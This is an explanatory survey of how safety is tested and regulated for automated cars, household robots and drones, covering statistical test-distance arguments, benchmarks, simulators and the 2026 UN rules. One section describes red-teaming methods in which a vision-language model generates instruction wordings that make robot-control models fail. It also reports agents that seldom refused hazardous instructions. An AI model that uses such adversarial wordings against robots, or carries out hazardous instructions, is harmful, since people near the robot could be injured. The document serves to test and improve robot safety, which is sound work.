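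Testers can shorten the test drive by counting an event that comes before the harm. Suppose the acceptable rate of injuries from needless braking is one in 100 million km. If another car is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 5% of those, and 20% of the collisions injure someone, then one needless braking in 1,000 causes an injury. The acceptable rate of needless braking is therefore one in 100,000 km, which takes about 300,000 km to demonstrate instead of 300 million. But testers have to justify all three percentages, which can depend on the system. For example, an ADS that is used mostly in dense traffic will have a car close behind more often.

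### Conservative Bayesian inference

None of these rules accounts for evidence that existed before the test, such as thorough verification of the emergency braking system, but Bayesian inference does. Assessors start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when failures are rare, the details they invent can determine the result.

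Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. Assessors state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident the car meets an engineering goal. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Let a be the prior confidence that the fatality rate per mile is no higher than the goal g, and let p be the higher rate that the assessors want to rule out. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

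a(1 − g)ⁿ / [a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This is the worst case because it assumes that a good car only just meets the goal and that a bad car is only just worse than p, which makes the two hardest to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues set p to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and g to a hundredth of it. Reaching 95% confidence then takes:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
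|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, which uses no prior, is almost the same as the result for someone who thinks the car equally likely to meet the goal or miss it. (The 50% row follows from the formula and is not in the paper.)

With 90% prior confidence, one death during testing raises the required test distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million by Kalra and Paddock's method. The assessors have said only that the car meets the goal, so it might be far better than the goal, and such a car would almost never cause a death. In the worst case, the death is therefore strong evidence that the car misses the goal. The size of the increase depends on the lowest failure rate that the assessors consider possible, here one death in 10¹⁵ miles, which nobody can measure.

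The method can also carry evidence from one software version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, or five weeks for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million for a new car with the 90% prior. The new version needs more miles because the belief that it is no worse than its predecessor is weaker than the prior belief assumed for the new car.

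Assessors need detailed test records as well as a cautious prior. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that records without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when used conservatively. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows or overrides the car's planned movement. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers. If the log records only "four failures", assessors can't distinguish this monitor from one that missed four dangers. Even a detailed log is hard to judge, because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary.

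### How low a failure rate testing can show

A strong prior saves a great deal of driving, but somebody has to justify it. Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem for aircraft, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If assessors start with no useful prior knowledge and a system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

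t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a machine runs 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it would first have to run a billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. A shorter test would be enough only if testers were almost convinced of the machine's reliability beforehand, and then the test would add little to their confidence.

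The human benchmark for cars is less demanding. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, which a large fleet can cover. A car 100 times safer would have one death in 370 million hours, which is close to the aircraft requirement. With a big enough fleet, testing can therefore show that a car is no worse than human drivers, but not that it has reached the engineering goal in the 2020 example.

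Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that other evidence can make up for the limits of testing. Assessors who start with no opinion of a development process, then see it produce ten successful systems out of ten, should give the next system only an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Backup systems help less than one would expect from their separate failure rates, because an input that is difficult for one system is often difficult for its backup too.

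Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful, because a car may have a simple safety system, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. That is a reasonable basis for some prior confidence, but 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a very strong claim. They say that such beliefs can be argued for in practice, though not necessarily for a goal that strict. The figure of 69 million miles therefore shows how far a maker would need to drive if it had evidence for such a belief. Without that evidence, it would need to drive much further.

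### Choosing an acceptance target

All of these calculations need an acceptable failure rate. The average human driver's rate is the easiest benchmark to measure, but it varies over time and between places. RAND gives 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States for 2015 and 1.09 for 2013. The average also includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. Suppose they drive 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 45% higher than that of the other drivers, so a car that only matched the average would be more dangerous for most of the people who switched to it.

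Requiring the car to beat a careful driver removes this problem but requires more test miles. In the same example, the acceptable crash rate falls by about a third, so the failure-free distance grows from 275 million to about 400 million miles. A careful driver's crash rate is also harder to measure, since crash statistics do not record how many miles careful people drive. The driver model in UN Regulation 157 avoids the need for a rate, because testers apply it to one scenario at a time. The two approaches can give different results, since a car might have half as many crashes as the average driver and still hit a pedestrian whom almost any attentive person would have avoided.

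ISO 21448 requires the absence of unreasonable risk, but the maker must choose a rationale before that limit can be expressed as a number. The rationales it lists include a positive risk balance (the system prevents more harm than it causes), safety at least as good as that of comparable existing systems, and risk as low as reasonably possible. Under the last of these, a car twice as safe as human drivers would still be unacceptable if its maker knew of a cheap repair and had not made it, although the same car would pass a comparison with the average driver.

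## Testing robots other than cars

A car maker can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, but the maker of a household robot has no such figure, because nobody keeps national records of how often people do household tasks, such as carrying a drink, or how often they fail at them. Without such records, testers have little data to build an operational profile from.

The closest substitute is injury data. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on Google DeepMind's robot-control models, describes safety tests that draw on US hospital injury reports. These reports show how people get hurt, but they leave out the times someone did the same thing safely, so they cannot show how likely an injury is. They also describe accidents people have had, and a robot may cause different kinds.

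The missing profile matters because robots are much better at some tasks than at others. In July 2026, DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3% of trials and from the floor in 45.7%, according to figures reproduced in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026). A robot with these success rates will succeed about 70% of the time if 80% of its pick-ups are from shelves and 20% are from the floor, but only about 52% of the time if those shares are reversed.

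The job also varies more than driving does. A car has to reach a destination without hitting anything, but a household robot takes open-ended instructions in ordinary language. A robot arm also has to touch things with the right force, such as gripping a glass without dropping or breaking it. Scalds, cuts, fires and spills can happen without a collision. Humanoids can fall on people, and drones have to avoid obstacles above and below them as well as ahead.

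### One kitchen task as a set of tests

Suppose someone asks a robot to bring a cup from the kitchen counter. As with a driving scenario, testers can turn this sentence into parameters with several values each:

| Parameter | Values to test | Examples of what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Empty plastic cup, full mug of hot tea, thin wine glass | The robot spills the tea or cracks the glass |
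| Layout | Cup alone, cup behind a knife, cup at the counter's edge | The arm sweeps the knife onto the floor |
| Lighting | Daylight, one dim lamp, low sun in the camera | The robot misjudges where the handle is |
| Wording | "Bring me the cup", "Could you get my drink?", "Cup, please, quick" | The robot takes the wrong object or moves too fast |
| People | Nobody near, an adult reaching for the same cup, a toddler on the floor | The arm hits a hand, or tea lands on the child |

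These values make 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Running each one 50 times would take 12,150 trials. At five minutes per trial, including putting everything back, one robot would have to run day and night for six weeks.

A tester can vary distance and brightness over numerical ranges, but no such range covers every way a person might ask a robot for a cup. The right result also depends on the circumstances. If a toddler is in the way, the robot should perhaps wait or ask for help, but a test that checks only whether the cup arrived would count either response as a failure.

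### Searching for failures

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) automated the search for wordings of instructions that make a robot fail. They gave a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, a picture of the robot's surroundings and a brief description of a task. The model wrote several sets of instructions for the task, and the program kept the most varied set. A simulated robot then tried to follow those instructions. The program added the ones that failed to the next prompt as examples, so later rounds produced more like them.

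The researchers tested 3D-Diffuser, a model that controls a robot arm, on two collections of simulated tasks, CALVIN and RLBench. In CALVIN, its success rate fell from 90% with the original instructions to 53% with the generated ones. In RLBench, it fell from 79% to 3%. Simply rephrasing CALVIN's instructions reduced success to about 67%. Instructions refined against 3D-Diffuser also caused many failures in another model, GR-1.

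Karnik and colleagues suggest that the result on RLBench was so poor because 3D-Diffuser was trained on instructions written to a template. This is plausible, so the 3% may reflect narrow training more than unusually hard requests. Some generated instructions were also ambiguous. For a task that required turning a red block, one instruction was to rotate the block's position toward the right, which a person might take as a request to move it.

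The experiment measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it was safe, and a robot that does nothing fails its task without hurting anyone. The 53% also isn't a success rate for household use, because the program looked for difficult wording and nobody knows how often people use such wording.

Changes to the room are harder to test because someone has to move the furniture and lamps. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, RoboART, that predicts the effect of such changes without running each trial. It starts with images from the robot's cameras in ordinary conditions. An image generator edits them, for example by adding a person or changing the lighting, and a vision-language model chooses the best of four edits or rejects them all.

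RoboART then measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the robot's policy, the trained program that turns what the robot senses into movements. It compares the policy's internal representation of the image with those of ordinary images, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The prediction is

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images flagged.

Testers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags equals the robot's known failure rate in ordinary conditions. If the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time, they choose a threshold that flags 35 of 100 ordinary images. If the same threshold flags 80 of 100 images edited to show a dim kitchen, the predicted success rate there is 20%.

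Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials with real robots, using two policies and 12 changed conditions. On average, the predicted success rates were wrong by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would matter much more than having a person stand nearby. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

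Part of the error may come from the small number of real trials. If the researchers divided 500 trials evenly, each policy had only about 21 per condition, and chance alone would put a measured success rate about nine points away from a true rate of 50%, on average. Still, an average error of 19 points is far too large for checking whether a robot fails in 1% or 5% of uses. RoboART is more useful for deciding where to collect training data. Retraining with data from the three conditions where it predicted the worst performance raised success rates there two- to sevenfold.

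RoboART also uses only images from the start of a task, so it cannot detect a hazard that develops later, such as a hand entering the workspace.

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) learns where to look for a robot's failures. It first runs the robot under some known changes, such as different colours and lighting, and records which trials fail. A neural network then turns each trial's image and description into a list of 512 numbers, placing trials with the same outcome close together and those with different outcomes further apart. A reinforcement-learning program moves through this space and is rewarded for reaching failures quickly and penalised for repeating itself or straying far from recorded trials.

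This search uses few resources because the robot doesn't move. RoboMD infers the outcome at each point from the nearest recorded trial. In simulation and with a physical arm, it found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than methods based on vision-language models alone. But some points don't correspond to physically possible scenes, and the actual outcome at a point may differ from that of the nearest trial. If RoboMD predicts a failure with a red cube, engineers therefore need to run that trial, physically or in simulation, before they can treat the failure as a fault.

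### Drone test-generation competitions

Drone researchers have turned this search into a contest, the UAV Testing Competition. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), it began in 2024 at SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing, and ran at both SBFT and the testing conference ICST in 2025 and 2026. Entrants submit programs that design obstacle courses for a simulated drone. A program may place box-shaped obstacles anywhere in a 70 by 40 metre area, as long as they don't overlap.

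The drone flies a fixed mission with PX4-Avoidance, an open-source system that uses cameras to detect and avoid obstacles. A program scores well if the drone passes close to the obstacles and the courses differ from one another.

Each simulated flight can take several minutes. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes an entry to the 2025 contest that saves time with a simpler simulator, which uses the same route planner and runs about ten times faster. If a full simulation takes five minutes, a tester with one hour could run 12 courses in full, or screen 60 with the simpler simulator in the first half hour and run the six most promising in full in the second.

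The 2025 contest counted a flight as dangerous if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The layout of the course can make a flight dangerous by this criterion even if the drone has no fault. If two boxes stand less than 3 metres apart, any drone that flies between them will come within 1.5 metres of at least one, so the result shows a fault only if a safer route was available. The contest scores simulated flights, so a dangerous one still needs to be checked with a physical drone.

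### Refusing, noticing and acting safely

A robot needs to refuse dangerous requests, notice dangers that nobody mentioned, and carry out ordinary tasks safely, and being good at one of these doesn't guarantee being good at the others. For example, it should refuse to put a plastic cup on a lit stove. If a toddler walks towards it while it is carrying hot tea, it has to notice the child and stop without spilling the tea.

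*SafeAgentBench* (2024) mainly tests planning and refusal in simulated homes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 750 tasks in it, 450 of them hazardous, covering ten kinds of physical danger. The agents tested at its launch refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. Replacing the language model with a better one improved the agents' planning but barely improved awareness of danger. These results come from 2024 models and are a poor guide to what current models would do.

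*AGENTSAFE* uses 1,350 hazardous tasks to test separately whether an agent perceives the danger, makes a safe plan and carries it out. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the main finding of *AGENTSAFE* as a gap between perception and action, because many agents perceived hazards but did not plan or act safely. A test of perception alone would have missed these failures.

*IS-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent takes precautions at the right time during ordinary household tasks in which dangers arise along the way. It has 161 scenarios with 388 risks. For example, if the agent wipes a dirty plate after putting food on it, the plate ends up clean but the food is contaminated, and a test that checked only the final scene could pass the agent.

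In *IS-Bench*, the main difficulty was noticing the danger, which seems to conflict with the *AGENTSAFE* result. This may be because *AGENTSAFE* gives the agent hazardous instructions, while an agent in *IS-Bench* has to recognise a danger during a harmless task. Prompting agents to reason about safety helped in *IS-Bench*, but they completed fewer tasks. A robot that never moves would avoid most harm, so testers should measure task completion as well as safety.

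Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test a model's judgement using text, images and video. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presented the original set. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presented its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models can judge the risk of injury, obey the limits of a particular robot body and recognise danger as it develops in a video. Models did better with text than with images and video. On the tests of physical limits, every major model, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, violated the constraints at least 30% of the time, according to *ARC* (2026).

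Scores on related tests were much higher by July 2026, when DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's actions and directs a separate control model. Utomo lists these results:

| Test | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT 5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
| Detecting people within one metre | 51.1% | 83.4% | 77.1% | 93.0% |

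The older ER 1.6 came out only in April 2026, so scores in this field go out of date within months. The table also shows why one safety score isn't enough, since Claude Opus 5 followed safety instructions better than GPT 5.6 Sol but was worse at detecting people.

A single percentage for detecting people also combines missed people with false alarms, which have very different consequences. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* lists ISO 13849-1 among the reliability standards that AI systems would eventually have to meet. Under that standard, a safety function at performance level d has less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A score of 93% on a set of test questions is far from enough evidence that a system meets that limit.

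ER 2 can also act on what it detects. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests this role more fully. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands to the control model, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. Utomo notes that DeepMind's launch announcement gives no scores for the benchmark.

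Even with a perfect planner, the control model could still make the robot spill the tea. Google DeepMind's official model description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work.

### What 50 trials without a failure show

Measuring how often a robot fails requires repeated trials of the whole machine. Suppose it brings the cup safely in 50 real trials out of 50. If the trials are independent, the formula for failure-free road miles gives the highest failure probability p that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

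p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The robot could therefore still fail in almost 6% of uses. At that rate, a home robot that brings ten cups a day would fail about four times a week. If the robot had failed once in the 50 trials, its failure rate could be as high as 9.1%.

Testers would need 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 250 hours at five minutes per trial, to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The result would apply only to the mix of conditions they tested, so 50 trials with an empty plastic cup in daylight are no evidence of how the robot would handle hot tea at night.

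### Ranking robots and predicting their failure rates

Simulators can run far more trials, but ordinary physics simulators need a detailed model of every object, and liquids and soft materials are difficult to simulate. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), DeepMind's robotics team instead used Veo 2, a model that generates video. They trained it further on robot recordings to generate what the robot's four cameras would show next, given an image of the scene and a series of planned arm positions. The policy controlling the robot responds to the generated images with new movements, and this repeats for eight seconds.

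The researchers compared these videos with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. In ordinary conditions, they tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks. People watched the generated videos and judged each attempt a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

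One of the study's measures is the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, researchers find every other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. They take the largest real-world difference in success rate among those pairs, or zero if there are none, and average the results over all policies. A score of 0 means that the simulator ranks every pair in the right order, but its success rates can still be inaccurate.

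Suppose three policies really succeed 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and a simulator predicts 45%, 40% and 30%. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, so the rank violation is 0, and the correlation is 1. But it predicts a 55% failure rate for the best policy, whose real failure rate is 10%. A developer could use this simulator to choose a policy, but not to decide whether the policy is safe enough for a kitchen.

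The team also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They used an image generator to edit the first frame and then built matching real scenes. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. If that correlation covers only the four changed conditions, it is modest evidence, because unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

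Researchers can use the same simulator to find dangerous robot behavior without putting anyone at risk. They generated scenes with a hazard and gave the policy an ambiguous request in each. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. When asked to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard. The robot behaved in the same unsafe way when the team recreated both situations with real props.

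These examples go further than ASIMOV's questions because the danger arises from the robot's own movements. The study doesn't count how many simulated dangers failed to recur with real props, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The simulator also has two weaknesses that matter for a robot that has to lift a cup by its handle. It has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

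DeepMind's results from July 2026 show a similar pattern in a different kind of test. Utomo lists how well two planning models did when directing a real robot's control model, a simulated one, and a person operating a robot remotely:

| What the planner directs | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person operating the robot | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| Real control model | 48.6% | 60.0% |
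| Simulated control model | 37.4% | 42.9% |

Simulation ranked the planners correctly, but the older one scored 11 points lower there than with the real control model, and the newer one scored 17 points lower. This cut the newer planner's improvement over the older one by about half, from 11.4 points to 5.5. Differences between the real and simulated tasks could explain some of this, but the unequal gaps suggest that developers shouldn't correct a simulator's scores by adding a fixed number of points.

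### Combining real and simulated trials

Testers can correct a simulator more reliably by running some of the same trials in reality. Suppose a robot attempts 50 kitchen scenes both in simulation and in reality. It succeeds in 30 of the simulated scenes and 40 of the real ones, including the real versions of those 30. The testers then simulate 5,000 more scenes, and the robot succeeds in 55% of them.

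The robot did better in the 50 matching simulations (60%) than in the larger set, so those 50 scenes were probably a little easier than average. The formula for paired driving tests applies here too. The best correction factor β is the covariance of the real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones, or 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5. The corrected success rate is

0.80 + 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.60) = 0.775.

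The 95% interval narrows from about 11 percentage points on either side to about 9, roughly what 80 real trials would give. The 5,000 simulations are useful, but they replace only about 30 real trials. As in the driving case, they would not help if the robot passed all 50 real trials, because β would be zero and the upper limit on its failure rate would still be almost 6%.

Another method uses the simulator only to sort scenes into easy and hard ones. It suits simulators that rank scenes well by difficulty but predict success rates poorly. Suppose easy scenes make up 80% of uses, and the robot's true success rate is 95% on easy scenes and 50% on hard ones, or 86% overall. Testing it on 50 scenes drawn at random gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9.6 percentage points on either side. Testing it on 32 easy scenes and 18 hard ones, and weighting the results by each group's share of use,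 narrows this to about 7.6 points.

Poor sorting makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because every result still comes from a real trial. However, the testers still need an operational profile to know that 80% of uses are easy. A company could start building one by recording, in a supervised pilot, what people ask its robots to do and under what conditions, though the first customers' homes may differ from those of later customers.

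### Tasks that last minutes or hours

Fetching a cup from another room takes much longer than eight seconds. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can direct tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, according to Parada. A robot that has a 99.9% chance of getting each decision right and cannot recover from a mistake will complete a 200-decision task only 82% of the time. Longer tests are therefore needed to show whether robots notice and correct their own errors.

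This ability includes judging progress, which remains difficult. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 assigned video frames to the correct one of five stages of completion 57.4% of the time. It was much better at identifying when a particular event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy.

Butter-Bench, which DIGITIMES described in November 2025, tests a longer delivery. A robot leaves its charging dock, finds a pile of packages and works out which one probably contains butter. It then has to find a person who has moved, deliver the package, confirm receipt and return to the dock. The best models at the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 40%, compared with 95% for people. Those models are now more than a year old. The test also measures competence rather than safety, so a robot could bump into someone and still score well.

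Safety tests have been slower to move towards long, unscripted activity. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* finds that robot safety benchmarks remain concentrated in household simulators, with few open or realistic settings. In *IS-Bench*, only the agent's own actions change the scene, so it can't test how a robot responds when a toddler walks in during a task.

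A continuous household environment would need simulated people who move around, interrupt the robot and respond to what it does, much as simulated drivers respond to an automated car. It would also have to keep running after each task to reveal delayed problems. For example, a robot might successfully deliver a mug but leave it at the edge of the counter, where someone knocks it off an hour later.

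### Standards for humanoids

An industrial arm can usually respond to danger by cutting its power and stopping. A humanoid has to balance actively to stay upright, so if it cuts its power, it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. When ISO considered a new standard for such machines, the proposal noted that existing standards did not cover them. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these machines, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories.

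The resulting document, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026 and covers only industrial settings. For robots in homes and public places, a revision of the service-robot standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), was also unpublished in April 2026. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that standards lagged behind the technology.

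China has moved faster. Its market regulator has approved six national standards for humanoid robots, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). They are recommendations and take effect on April 1, 2027, according to Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). They cover general requirements, perception, planning, movement, handling objects and simulation test platforms. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the government has also proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including testing methods.

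Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters, gives some of the figures. Robots should move at no more than 0.5 metres per second near people. Using one arm, they should grasp rigid objects at least 90% of the time and soft or fragile ones at least 85% of the time. The standard for simulation platforms is meant to let different companies run the same scenes under the same rules, so their results are comparable.

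The grasping targets are minimum levels of competence, and a robot could meet them while failing to grasp 15 of every 100 wine glasses. Meeting them also proves little unless a number of trials is required, because nine successes in ten attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is above 61%. The speed limit is easier to check, and it reduces the force of an impact even when the robot fails to detect the person in front of it.

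## What regulators require and what road use has revealed

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It held two votes, on regulations with essentially the same requirements, because countries belong to two separate treaties. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, and Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. According to the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the 1958 agreement lets a maker sell a vehicle from one member country in the others without further checks, but the 1998 agreement has no such mutual recognition.

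The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that they rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The meeting report appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), part of an online catalogue of regulatory documents. The table lists the main duties, with illustrations based on the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van:

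| What the maker needs | What it is | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited company processes covering the ADS's whole life | A named team turns each reported near miss into a new test |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough | The maker claims that the car copes with hidden pedestrians and cites its results |
| Three kinds of test | Simulation, test track and real roads | Thousands of simulated cases, some repeated with a dummy, then street driving |
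| Credible test environments | Evidence that the test tools give trustworthy results | A comparison of simulated and real braking |
| Monitoring in service | Continuous checks and reports after release | A report to the authority when a car injures someone |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe these duties. The definition of a safety case follows Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data.

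The UN rules require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, but they do not fix a way to measure this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposed explanation that makers should show how they determine and apply the standard, with no single approach presumed to be better. One maker could therefore use a model of a human driver's reactions and another a crash rate, although the two methods can give different results for the same car.

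In comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, supported adoption but objected to this vagueness. It also complained that the simulator requirements cover individual staff qualifications yet set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The missing benchmark matters because a number of passed tests means little without an acceptable failure rate to compare it with. Later work on the guidance did not supply a benchmark. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of "sufficient" testing for the ADS's fallback response, which brings the vehicle to safety when it cannot continue. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the revised text dropped its references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and encouraged makers to justify the number of scenarios they chose.

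### When the rules take effect

News reports differed on when the rules would enter into force. UN News expected it to happen in about a month, while a UN official told AFP it would be January 2027, in a report carried by The Straits Times.

The official notice, dated 30 July 2026, supports the later date for Regulation 185. In it, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will enter into force when that period ends, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. That seems unlikely, since more than half the parties voted in June, all in favour. A country can also opt out without blocking the others.

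The vote established Global Technical Regulation 26, but each country must then bring all or part of it into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A country that finds it cannot do so must notify the UN forum and give its reasons.

### Who chooses the tests

Makers choose most of the tests because they must produce the evidence for their own safety case. An assessor then runs confirmatory tests to check the maker's claims. Under another of the Commission's April proposals, the assessor selects the scenarios for these tests and may draw on the maker's description of the system and the claims in the safety case. The tests may take place in simulation and may fall inside, at the edge of, or outside the ODD.

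Starting from the safety case helps an assessor target the claims that matter most, but the safety case is the maker's own account and cannot include a type of scenario that the maker overlooked. Using the maker's simulator creates a similar weakness, because if the simulator does not model glare, for example, the confirmatory tests will not include it either.

Whether makers learn the confirmatory tests in advance could determine how much those tests prove, but the published summaries of the guidance contain no rule on this. Suppose an ADS would hit the pedestrian in 5% of the cases that the van scenario's ranges allow. If an assessor draws 60 of those cases at random, the car has less than a 5% chance of passing them all, since 0.95⁶⁰ is 0.046. If the maker has the 60 cases beforehand, its engineers will find about three failures and can adjust the software until those cases pass. The car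 then passes every test but may still fail in almost 5% of the other cases.

This can happen without deliberate cheating, because engineers work on the failures they know about, and fixing a known case may not fix similar ones. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing the ranges but keeping the exact values secret. A maker could then prepare only by making the car work across the whole range, which is the purpose of the test. Repeating the assessment with new cases after a software update would also show whether earlier repairs had fixed similar cases.

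The assessor's choices matter beyond its own country because of mutual recognition. In January, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence would also apply to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. A car approved after weak tests in one country could therefore be driven in many others.

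In September 2026, regulators set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sharing could let one country test for a failure that happened in another, though exact cases are also easier for manufacturers to obtain when more people have them. GlobalAutoRegs also records that the United Kingdom found requirements in Regulation 185 with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Japan wants the next phase to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Its concerns include that such a system's behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the cause of a crash is hard to find.

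### The European Union, China and the United States

The main markets differ most in who decides that a vehicle is safe enough:

| Rules | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority | Due to take effect around 30 January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | An approval authority, with help from technical services | In force |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | The government, through control of market access | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 |
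| US federal rules | The maker, by certifying its own vehicles | No federal standard yet for how an ADS drives |

The European Union combines performance requirements and tests with documentation from manufacturers. Because automated driving systems are complex, manufacturers must use this documentation to demonstrate that their system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. Authorities assess the technical requirements under a separate annex. An amendment revised that annex and added another for automated valet parking.

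China's standard, by contrast, does not cover automated parking. It is mandatory for cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems and requires makers to run simulation, track and road tests, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). At Level 3, a person has to take over when the system prompts them, so the vehicle must monitor whether that person is ready. If nobody takes over, the ADS must itself bring the vehicle to a safer state, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the text. China's representative told the UN working group in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions.

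The United States voted for the global regulation, but the regulation's safety-case approach fits poorly with US law, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and standards must be written in objective, measurable terms. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules on a company's internal processes go beyond what such standards traditionally cover. It suggests putting documentation and reporting requirements in other kinds of regulation.

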